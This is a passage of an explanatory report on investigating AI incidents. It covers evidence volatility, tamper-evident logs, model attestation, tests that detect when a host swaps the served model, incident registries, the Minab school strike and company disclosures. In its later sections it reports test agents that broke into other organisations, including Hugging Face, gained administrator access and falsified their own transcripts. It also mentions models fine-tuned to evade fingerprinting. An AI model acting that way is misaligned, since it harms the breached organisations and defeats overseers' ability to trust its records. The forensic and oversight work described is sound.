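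These standards are still changing. TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) notes that the generative AI fields had no official release as of August 21. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logging, reached its final draft in spring 2026, and that a related European standard reached the enquiry stage. Neither was finished as of early June.

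### Which evidence disappears first

Investigators of computer crime follow an order of volatility, which means that they first save whatever will disappear soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun took the idea from RFC 3227, a guideline for collecting digital evidence, and propose nine levels for AI systems:

| Level | Evidence | How an investigator can get it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working memory of the AI chips | Hardly at all, unless someone installed recording tools beforehand |
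| 2 | The context as the model received it | Only if the service logged or intercepted it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Only if someone was capturing the traffic |
| 4 | The server's main memory | By copying it, though tools for interpreting AI software's data are immature |
| 5 | Logs of requests, replies and routing | Usually easily, if they exist |
| 6 | Document store | By making a dated copy before it changes |
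| 7 | Saved records of an agent's actions, and its memory | If the scaffolding keeps them |
| 8 | Weights and checkpoints | Easily, for whoever holds them |
| 9 | Training data and the history of the training | Usually only through the original developer |

The first three levels are normally gone by the next day unless someone was recording at the time. The evidence that lasts longest is often the best evidence of poisoning, but the injured party usually can't get access to it.

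Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this the volatility-reachability inversion. It is a serious obstacle when the cause lies in the model, but it matters less in the refund case, where the shop itself holds the edit history.

They recommend collecting the most volatile available evidence first, even if more durable evidence would be more informative. They have not tested their procedure on a large set of real investigations, and a company should adapt the order to its own system. For example, if the shop keeps logs for 30 days but overwrites its help pages every night, it should copy the document store before the logs, although the store comes lower in the table.

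### Cost, privacy and zero-retention contracts

Complete logs take up a lot of space. If the shop's assistant handles 50,000 requests a day, each with a context of 20,000 tokens (roughly 80 kilobytes), full copies take up 4 gigabytes a day, or about 730 gigabytes in six months, which a shop can afford to store. A provider that handles a billion such requests a day would need 80 terabytes for each day of logs.

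Much of this text is repeated. Every request contains the same system prompt, many contain the same help pages, and each new message in a conversation comes with all the earlier ones. A company can store each distinct text once and afterwards log only its hash. If nine-tenths of the text is repeated, this cuts the volume to about a tenth.

Privacy is a harder problem, because users tell assistants about their health, money and families. OpenTelemetry suggests that live services store the text of conversations separately from the monitoring data, with stricter access, and put only a reference to it in the log. Most engineers can then see that a request failed without being able to read the conversation.

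Redaction can remove the evidence along with the personal data. A program that masks every account number would prevent anyone from checking whether the number in the assistant's reply was the one in the notice. The shop should instead replace each number with a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key, and keep the key away from the log. Identical numbers would have identical hashes, so they could still be matched. An ordinary hash would not protect the numbers, because an eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and someone with the log could hash all of them within minutes and look up the original.

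Zero-retention agreements protect customers because a provider can't leak or hand over text it has deleted. The customer can still keep its own copy. If the contract allows it, the provider can also keep a hash of each request and reply, which reveals little about a long text. If the customer later produces its copy, a matching hash will prove that the provider processed exactly that text. A screenshot isn't enough, because the text has to match exactly.

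Ezell and colleagues accept that such a contract may make a full investigation impossible, and suggest that providers offer these contracts only to carefully selected customers. For all other customers, they recommend keeping complete logs for a limited period, or longer if an incident needs further investigation. Providers could set a longer period from the start when an agent helps with financial decisions, can make purchases or deals with material about weapons. Anthropic already made a similar exception in 2025 by keeping data from detected violations of its usage policies for up to two years.

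Holding data after an alert works only if the alert comes before the relevant logs are deleted. In 2025, complaints about Claude jumped 24 days after the routing bug began. If the logs had gone back only seven days, the engineers could not have compared requests from before and after the bug appeared, whereas 30 days of logs would have covered its start.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The events must be relevant to recognising risks, to the provider's monitoring of the product after its sale, or to monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

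The article lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who checked the result. The article does not require a company to save the full context of a language model's reply or to protect the log from tampering.

Providers must keep any logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise (activeMind.legal's *Article 19*). The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same rule for deployers. Six months would have been enough for every investigation described so far, if the logs contained the right information. However, the rule covers only logs under the company's control, so a bank that uses another company's model has to keep the logs it holds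 but not those on the model provider's servers.

None of the three duties applies yet, as of December 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for use by public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030. A shop's support assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

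The same law lets the Commission's AI Office order companies under its supervision to keep data and documents that it needs to check compliance. Such an order can stop a routine deletion, but it doesn't help if the company has already deleted the text or never recorded it.

### Hash chains and append-only storage

Someone who causes an incident may want to change the log afterwards. A hash chain makes such changes visible:

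1. The logging program writes the first entry and computes its hash.
2. It hashes the second entry together with the first hash. Every later entry follows the same rule, *h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*), so the latest hash depends on all the entries before it.
3. At regular intervals, the company sends the latest hash to an outside party, which stores it with the time.
4. An investigator later recomputes the chain from the saved entries and compares the result with the outside copy.

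If someone has changed, removed or inserted an entry, the hashes no longer match. The outside copy is essential, because an intruder who controls the log server can alter an entry and recompute the hashes that follow it. If the shop sends out a hash every hour on the hour, an intruder who gets in at 14:40 can rewrite only the entries since 14:00 undetected.

Append-only storage allows new entries but blocks anyone from changing or deleting old ones until a set date. It prevents damage that a hash chain would only reveal, so it makes sense to use both. The protection fails if an administrator can switch it off, because an intruder who has stolen the administrator's password could do the same.

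A company can also arrange the hashes in a tree, where each hash is computed from two in the level below. It can then prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries by disclosing only that entry and about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A regulator could check one customer's conversation this way without reading anybody else's.

None of this proves that an entry was correct when the program wrote it. If a bug records the wrong model version, the chain will preserve the mistake. The chain also can't show that the log is complete, since a request that bypassed the logging program would not be recorded. The shop can check for missing requests by comparing the number of log entries with the number of requests on the provider's bill.

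Deleting a customer's message from a hash chain would break the chain, so the sample entry includes only a hash of the conversation, and the text is kept elsewhere. If privacy rules require the shop to delete the text, it can do so without breaking the chain, but nobody can then replay the request.

### Signed models and documents

To sign a model, a developer hashes the file of weights and uses a private key to produce a signature for that hash. A server with the matching public key checks the signature before it loads the file. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but the file may still be poisoned, or the key may have been stolen. An attacker can also install an older signed version with known weaknesses unless the server checks the version number.

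A signature on the weights alone would have revealed nothing about most of the incidents with an operational cause. The instructions that made Grok misbehave, the reasoning bug in Claude Code and Anthropic's faulty method of choosing tokens were outside the weights. It is therefore better to sign a list of everything in a release, including the system prompt, scaffolding, serving software and default settings. Dehghantanha and Homayoun mention an "AI bill of materials" for recording a model's components and origin. They also cite fingerprinting methods that help show whether one model derives from another, which could be useful if somebody has secretly swapped the model.

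Documents need similar records. A document store can keep every revision and record when it was made, which account made it and who approved it. It can also have the editor's account sign the text. The assistant's search could then ignore any page without a valid signature and approval. In the refund case, this would have excluded the notice that a supplier uploaded without permission.

A signed page can still be false. An employee may have mistyped the account number, or someone with the employee's password may have signed a forgery.

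### Proving which model answered

A business that uses another company's model usually knows only the version name that came with the reply. If the provider updates the model before an investigation starts, nobody outside the provider can check whether the model they are testing is the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for version attestation, which is verifiable, dated proof that links an output to a model version, its configuration, the state of the document store and the system that served it. They note that the AI Act doesn't define such a mechanism.

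Secure hardware could supply part of it. Some chips have a protected area whose contents even the server's administrator can't normally read or change. Attestation could then work as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the service starts, the chip hashes the software that it loads into the protected area, and that software hashes the weights, system prompt and settings.
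3. The chip signs these hashes, together with a new public key whose private half never leaves the protected area.
4. For each reply, the service signs a hash of the request and the reply with the private half of the new key. The customer can put a random number in the request to make sure that the signature isn't an old one.
5. The customer checks both signatures and compares the hashes with those that the provider has published for each version.

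This could settle whether a published system prompt is the one in use, which Grok's published prompts left open. The provider would not have to reveal the weights, because a hash is enough for the comparison.

Attestation shows what software and model were loaded, not whether they worked properly. A chip that silently miscalculates may produce a wrong answer with a valid signature. The proof also covers only what is inside the protected area. If a router outside it sends the request to the wrong model, the signature will correctly identify that model, and someone has to notice that it isn't the one the customer asked for. Retrieved pages need separate records. The method also depends on the manufacturer and on the chip's protection, which researchers have broken on several designs.

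Even perfect attestation doesn't guarantee that a replay will give the same answer, because batch sizes and tool responses can still differ.

### Chain of custody

Once investigators have collected the evidence, they need a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held it and what they did with it. They usually hash each file on collection, store the original where nobody can change it, work only on copies and write down every transfer. Anyone who later doubts the evidence can hash the original again and compare the result with the recorded hash.

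This works well for weights and old logs, which no longer change. Document stores and an agent's memory change all the time, so investigators have to save a copy at a particular moment. Suppose the assistant gives a wrong number on Monday and the shop copies its folder on Thursday. With careful custody, the shop can prove that nobody has altered the copy since Thursday, but the planted notice may have disappeared on Tuesday. The copy should include the edit history and the exact time it was made.

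The evidence also belongs to several organisations. In the refund case, the shop has the documents, the provider has its server records, and a regulator may need both. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider custody across organisations an unsolved problem, because much of the evidence is confidential and providers have no standard way to disclose it. The companies could at least exchange hashes of their records as soon as they suspect an incident, which would make later changes detectable without revealing the records themselves.

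When investigators use language models to read the logs, as Hugging Face did, the models' summaries and decoded commands are interpretations. Investigators should store them separately from the original logs, along with the model's name, its version and the instructions it received, so that others can check them.

### Keeping the record out of the system's reach

Hash chains, signatures and custody protect a record only from the moment they are applied. If an agent can alter its own transcript before then, these measures will preserve the altered version. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which shows that this can happen.

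Other parts of the system should therefore write the record. The server that runs the model can save the exact context and everything the model generated. Each tool can log the calls it receives, and the document store can log the pages it returns. They should send these entries directly to a separate log server, using credentials that let them add entries but not read, change or delete them. The agent should have no credentials for the log server and no network connection to it.

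Keeping an agent's logs on infrastructure the agent also uses is risky, even if the agent has few permissions at first. Once OpenAI's test agents became administrators of Artifactory, they could have changed any logs stored only there. Copies on a separate server would have survived both such changes and the later rebuild.

Separate records also let investigators check one against another. If a tool's log contains a command that is missing from the agent's transcript, the transcript is incomplete or somebody has altered it. A gap alone doesn't prove tampering. Wijk and colleagues' data lacked a small fraction of the agents' communication and activity, and ordinary collection problems can leave similar gaps. But if the transcript and the tool's log show different commands at the same moment, a collection problem is an unlikely explanation.

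The shop's help pages and its logs should also have different administrators, because an employee who can edit both could plant a notice and remove the evidence. The company still controls its log server and may prefer one explanation of an incident to another, so an outside party should hold the latest hash before anyone knows there will be an investigation. In general, records must be written where the system under investigation can't alter them, and that system includes the company if its own conduct is in question.

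## What can outsiders find out without the company's records?

Customers rarely see the logs that would show what caused a bad answer. But they can send the service their own test prompts and, if they have trustworthy replies for comparison, find out whether the company is serving the model it claims to serve.

### Comparing a service with a reference copy

A single changed answer proves little, because replies vary anyway. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare many replies at once, using only their text. The tester needs a reference, which for an open-weight model can be a copy run from the developer's published weights. The test then works as follows:

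1. The tester sends the same prompts to the reference and to the service, at the same temperature. Gao and colleagues used 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages and asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens. Ten continuations per snippet gave them 250 replies from each source.
2. A program takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token.
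3. It averages the counts for pairs of reference replies (*R*), pairs of service replies (*S*) and mixed pairs (*M*), and computes *D* = *R* + *S* − 2*M*.
4. It pools the replies to each prompt, divides them at random into two groups and computes *D* again. It repeats this many times to see how large *D* gets by chance.
5. The tester reports a difference only if the real *D* is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. This sets the false-alarm rate at 5%.

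Suppose two reference replies agree at 12 positions on average, two service replies at 14, and a mixed pair at 10. Then *D* is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If both sources ran the same model in the same way, the three averages would be about equal and *D* would be close to 0.

With 250 replies from each source, the test typically detected 77% of altered models. The alterations were watermarks (hidden statistical marks in the text) and quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory and computing time). The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it always detected when the service ran a completely different model, except for some pairs within the Llama family, which it told apart about 75% of the time.

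Gao and colleagues tested nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. For 11 of 31 combinations of company and model, the outputs differed from those of Meta's published weights. Chance alone would produce one or two such differences. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Outsiders can't run a reference copy of a closed model, but a customer can save replies while the service is working well and test later replies against them. The test shows whether the service has changed, but not whether it was right to begin with. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a customer who ran the test every day would get about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05). Confirming each alarm with a second test on new replies would bring that below one.

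The test is poor at finding rare faults. When Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, a sample of 250 replies would have included about two faulty ones.

### Honest differences and evasion

Newer tests try to detect services that replace the model in only some replies. They must also avoid flagging honest hosts (companies that run other developers' models) that use different settings. *AgentProv* (2026) found that a host's own system prompt can cause text-based tests to report a swap when there was none. It instead examines which tool a model chooses in a given situation, because small changes to the prompt rarely affect that choice. It detected the swap in all 630 pairs of models it tested.

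*API-TAIL* (2026) tests for a substituted model while allowing for differences in temperature and other settings. A high temperature can make the claimed model write something unusual, but a reply from a different model tends to look unusual for the claimed model at every temperature. The test counts such replies and compares the total with what the claimed model produces under a range of legitimate settings. On 26 honest services, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

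*KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. It caught all 155 model substitutions in its main test and raised no false alarms on 16 unchanged services. With only 16 such services, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 17%.

A dishonest host may also try to cheat the test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a host could recognise unusual-looking test prompts and send only those to the real model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites research in which a weaker model was fine-tuned to pass fingerprinting tests as a stronger one.

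Some resellers appear to serve something other than what they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three unofficial resellers. At one of them, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave statistically different answers from the official versions on both maths and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the result covers only the samples tested.

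### Moonshot's comparison of hosts

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many other companies serve them. After complaints that Kimi K2 handled tool calls badly at some of these hosts, Moonshot sent each one 4,000 requests and compared the results with those from its own service. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports the November 15, 2025, results for two versions of the model.

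The first measure is how well a host's model agrees with Moonshot's about when to call a tool. It combines the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's service also made with the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. Moonshot's own service averaged only 76% when the company repeated the test with K2 Thinking, because the model's decisions are partly random. Moonshot therefore accepts scores above 73% for that version and above 80% for K2-0905. The second measure is the share of tool calls in a valid format.

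| Host | Valid tool calls, K2-0905 | Valid tool calls, K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| NovitaAI | 100% | 96.5%* |
| Groq | 100%* | not listed |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.0%* |
| Nebius | 84.5%* | not listed |
| vLLM (serving software) | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

(* Agreement with Moonshot's service was below the threshold.)

Two of the 14 outside services fell below the threshold for K2-0905, and two of 13 for K2 Thinking. Nebius's copy of K2-0905 made 644 tool calls, compared with 1,274 for Moonshot's. A customer would probably have thought the model wasn't looking things up.

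Six of the K2-0905 services produced tool calls in a valid format 72% to 76% of the time. Two of the six were vLLM and SGLang, open-source serving programs that many hosts use. Such similar results suggest a shared software problem more than separate decisions to save money. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* supports this explanation, since it recommends versions of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates, the files that determine how the software arranges a conversation for the model.

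Moonshot AI also advises hosts to install newer software, force the output into the right format and correct the names of earlier tool calls. Its own service corrects those names automatically before the model sees them, so a host could run the same weights and still do worse. Moonshot has an interest in the outcome because it competes with these hosts and uses its own service as the standard. It has published half of the test requests, so others can check at least some of the results.

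Moonshot AI's later account, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, traces many of the odd benchmark results that users reported to wrong sampling settings. The company also found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts. Its newer set of tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, so it requires far more computing than Gao and colleagues' audits.

### Why a difference doesn't reveal its cause

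When a service fails one of these tests, outsiders can't tell the cause from its replies. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* lists misconfiguration, cost control and misrepresentation as possible reasons for a substitution, and the host may also have been hacked.

A tester can narrow down what the host is running. If the service's replies don't match the full model's, the tester can quantise a local copy to 4 bits and repeat the test against that copy. A good match would suggest that the host quantised the model too. The host may have done so to save money, or an engineer may have loaded the wrong file.

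Tampering would be just as hard to recognise. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code and could often detect the change from its continuations of Wikipedia text. Their test might therefore flag a model that an attacker had retrained, but it might also flag one that the host had fine-tuned for a legitimate reason. If the published weights already contain a backdoor, the test finds no difference because the reference model has it too. Version attestation could identify the model directly, but it wouldn't show why the host was running it.

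The shop with the wrong account number would learn even less, because all three explanations for that number are compatible with an unchanged model.

### Incident databases

Outsiders can also look for patterns in published incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events involving AI agents and similar systems, disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of sources, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates. Each record needs a retrievable source and an exact quotation from it. The quotation only shows that somebody made a claim, so the claim may still be false.

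The labels distinguish harm that happened from harm that was only shown to be possible. Replit's deleted database counts as realised harm, while EchoLeak counts as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer. Another label records whether the agent acted, was the target, or gave someone output that they acted on. The researchers marked this label as debatable in 113 records.

If a source doesn't mention something, the label is "unknown", so a report that doesn't mention safeguards isn't treated as evidence that there were none. In 390 of the 487 records, the source doesn't report how the safeguards performed, and the agent's level of access to tools is unknown in all of them. The missing access information is a serious gap for anyone studying causes, since the dispute over the AWS outage was largely about permissions. The registry's category for failures without an adversary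 covers both model failures and operational errors.

A generative AI agent acted in 336 of the records, and 81 of those (24%) involved realised harm. Nobody knows how many agents were running or how many tasks they completed without trouble, so, as Kumar and colleagues point out, the 24% does not measure how often agents cause harm. The share also depends on who publishes the reports. Security researchers report many flaws that have harmed nobody, and removing the records from one research website raises the share to 31%. Removing the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

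The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. Among these 336 records, realised harm occurred in 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems and 8% of those involving assistants. But most of the assistant records come from researchers who reported or demonstrated a flaw, so the figures don't show that autonomy caused the higher rate of harm.

The AI Incident Database, which covers a wide range of AI systems, has optional labels for the known and potential causes of a failure, with a reason based on the evidence. If a news report quoted a shop's finding that someone had planted a false page, a labeller could record this as a known cause. If the report gave no cause and mentioned only that the assistant gave a wrong number, the labeller could record hallucination only as a potential cause. Counts of incidents by cause should keep known and potential causes separate, because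 the potential causes are informed guesses.

It is unclear how often two people would independently choose the same label. In the Agent Incident Registry, a second person reviewed all 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so Kumar and colleagues don't report an agreement rate. Disagreement would not be surprising, because the experts who labelled the Who&When benchmark were often unsure even with complete logs. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which may have influenced what they collected and how they labelled it.

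### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the death toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. US officials have told reporters that American forces were responsible. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for planning strikes, which included Anthropic's Claude. The public still does not know whether Maven or Claude contributed to the mistake.

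Press accounts agree that the military's information was out of date. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the American target database still listed it as a military site. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the target database. Maven may therefore have passed on an outdated entry, just as the shop's assistant might copy last year's help page.

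The accounts differ on what the software did. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame the people who compiled and checked the target lists. These sources think the compound was probably on a list the military had built up over decades. Albergotti says Claude was used to scan and summarise documents. But The Decoder reports that Maven, with Claude built in, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) also cites senior officials who said Maven helped identify priority targets. None of these accounts establishes that Maven or Claude suggested the school.

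Reports also conflict on whether staff received warnings about outdated intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the platform used to develop targets contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that people ignored them to save time. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a Bloomberg report that Maven didn't flag outdated information about the site, though some military staff had expected it to. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in a different program, or if they only flagged a file as old without mentioning the school.

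Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, but Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, gives a similar summary of the Bloomberg report. Both say officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation blamed outdated intelligence, very short deadlines and heavy reliance on AI. Erfan adds that the regional command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. More time might have helped, but The Decoder reports that people had reviewed the building several times over the years without correcting the database.

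Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding errors in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that rechecks intelligence and flags inconsistencies. The addition suggests Maven had lacked such a check, but not that Palantir was obliged to provide one. In June 2026, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

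The Pentagon had not published its findings as of November 26, according to O'Connor. A CNN report carried by the television station KEYT says that investigators submitted them to the regional command in April, and that an official blamed the later delay on the need to examine the failures further. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress called for the findings to be released in July. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would wait until after the November elections to release them.

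The following records would settle most of the dispute, if they exist:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The site's entry in the target database, with its edit history | What the military believed on the day, and who had last checked it |
| Maven's log for the site | Whether the software suggested or ranked the target, and which data it used |
| Claude's inputs and outputs concerning the site | Whether Claude had any role, and whether it left out a mention of the school |
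| The log of alerts | Whether a warning appeared, what it said and who dismissed it |
| Records of the legal and intelligence reviews | Which checks took place, and how long they took |
| Maven's specifications and training material | Whether staff had good reason to expect it to flag old data |

Investigators could also rerun the case on a copy of Maven as it was on February 28, once with the original data and once with the analyst's 2019 note added. If the software flagged the school only in the second run, the missing connection between the databases would be one reason it didn't flag the school originally. If it didn't flag the school in either run, connecting the databases would not have been enough, and a person would still have had to notice the note.

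## What do companies disclose about causes, and what must they?

AI companies usually decide when the public learns what they found about their own incidents, just as the Pentagon decides when to release its investigators' findings about Minab. The companies hold the records, name the cause and choose how much evidence to publish.

### Convenient causes

Most explanations of an incident serve someone's interests. Calling it user error protects the product. If an engineer's permissions caused the AWS outage, customers have no reason to avoid Kiro. Calling it an attack shifts the blame outside the company and makes the company a victim. xAI's description of the May 2025 change to Grok as an "unauthorized modification" had some of this effect, because it blamed an unnamed person who had broken the rules. Calling it a bug suggests that engineers have found and fixed the fault, while a bad tendency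 from training may return in the next model. Customers have interests too, and a shop that let every supplier upload files to its assistant's folder would probably rather blame the model.

When OpenAI and Anthropic published details of how their test agents had broken into other organisations, they put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes and on tasks that were too hard or impossible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Outside experts cited in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) partly agreed, blaming preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Those weaknesses explain how an agent got out but not why it tried, and they are easier to fix than whatever led it to try.

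A company's word is weak evidence for an explanation that suits it, though the explanation may still be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider sees a 50% chance that a user caused an outage. If the company would say "user error" 90% of the time when this is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the statement raises the chance only to 60% (0.45 / 0.75). An admission that hurts the company is much stronger evidence. If a company would blame its own training 40% of the time when training was the cause and 2% when it wasn't, the admission raises a 50% chance to about 95% (0.20 / 0.21). OpenAI made such an admission in August, when it reported that training had rewarded some of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

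### What four companies have shown

The table compares seven public accounts of incidents by the evidence each company offered for its stated cause.

| Account | Timeline | Evidence shown | Alternatives ruled out | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, server bugs (2025) | Dates and share of requests affected | How each bug worked | Deliberate cuts in quality, by denial | None named |
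| Anthropic, Claude Code (2026) | Dates of each change and repair | Result of removing a line from the prompt | The new model's training, by testing an older model; the API, without saying how | None named |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o (2025) | Dates of release and rollback | Description of the training changes | None | None named |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face (2026) | Main events, some to the minute | Excerpts from agents' reasoning and messages | An outside hacker, through the agents' transcripts | CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research |
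| xAI, Grok (May 2025) | Time of the change | None | None | None named |
| xAI, Grok (July 2025) | Start and length of the episode | Three lines of the prompt | Other instructions, by its own tests | None named |
| Amazon, AWS outage (2026) | Extent of the outage, but no sequence of events | None | The AI tool, by arguing that any tool could have done it | None named |

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion is the only one that names an outside check. It is also the only case in which the victim was another technology company that had already published evidence from its own logs, so OpenAI had less to gain from saying little.

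Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that even OpenAI's 37-page technical report left out the prompt it had given the agents. The report was almost all text, while Hugging Face's slightly shorter one included lines of code and evidence from its systems. The prompt matters because OpenAI's own tests showed that different instructions and scaffolding could greatly reduce the misconduct. Without it, outsiders can't judge how much of the behaviour came from the model and how much from its instructions.

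### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation by Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt is the most detailed outside review of an AI incident so far. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They agreed terms with OpenAI on July 29, 2026, and planned to spend two days at its offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

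Wijk and colleagues had to answer seven questions. These covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI also set the dates in scope, June 26 to July 13. The agreement excluded several other questions:

- how the behaviour arose in training
- whether it belonged to a wider pattern
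- how well the safeguards worked
- how OpenAI had investigated and responded

The review could therefore test OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but not its account of its own operational errors. The June 27 decision to let the run continue fell within the dates covered, but OpenAI's handling of it was out of scope. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding of the incident.

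OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

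The investigators couldn't run the research prototype that had carried out most of the intrusion, so they couldn't remove a message from an agent's context and see whether the same model still attacked. OpenAI said the prototype wasn't available to its own researchers either. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the intrusion, did much of the transcript reading. A second reading by another developer's model would have been a useful check.

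In the arrangement's defence, OpenAI let outsiders in while its own inquiry was still running, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and supplied more data when the investigators found gaps. Later visits also let Wijk and colleagues correct mistakes. They had first taken "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They call the exercise an excellent precedent, and admit that while drafting they considered whether a harsh process would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. They say that this affected some judgement calls but that they stand by their conclusions.

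A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* accused OpenAI of demanding extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral party to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gets after a plane crash, with the law requiring it if companies won't grant it.

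The terms don't seem to have prevented awkward findings. Wijk and colleagues contradicted the simpler explanation that the agents acted to get the answers to their test, and reported that some agents had falsified their transcripts. The scope was a more serious limit than the redactions, because OpenAI chose which parts of its conduct to exclude from examination.

### More incidents in old logs

A company that investigates one incident may find others. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement in July and found three break-ins in more than 141,000 test runs.

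OpenAI's count grew over the following months as staff searched the agents' logs. By mid-September the company had found roughly two dozen cases, according to an estimate from a person briefed on the matter, cited by the Reuters reporters Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*. By then the company, outside researchers and Australia's prime minister had made more than 15 incidents public. In early October, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) reported that OpenAI was reviewing roughly 50 petabytes of data. Two weeks later OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of them critical but had not discovered or disclosed them for months, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

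Mills (2026) reports a much larger figure in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*. Axios' sources said OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models did something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The total includes failed attempts and some tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the cases are not known to have caused real-world harm.

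These figures can all be correct because they count different things. Anthropic's three break-ins amount to about 0.002% of the runs it reviewed. If the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, as Mills' sources say, some kind of misbehaviour in a few per cent of them would produce tens of thousands of cases. A count that rises as a company searches old logs isn't evidence that the agents are getting worse. To show that, the company would have to apply one definition to equal samples of runs from different months.

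The search for other incidents helps diagnose each one. A single break-in through a badly configured server looks like an operational error, but a common cause in the model becomes more likely if agents in many different environments looked for ways around their restrictions. Reuters earlier reported that OpenAI's lawyers discouraged investigators from extending the Hugging Face inquiry to other incidents. OpenAI denies this. Two people told Seetharaman and colleagues that the process was locked down and shaped by lawyers.

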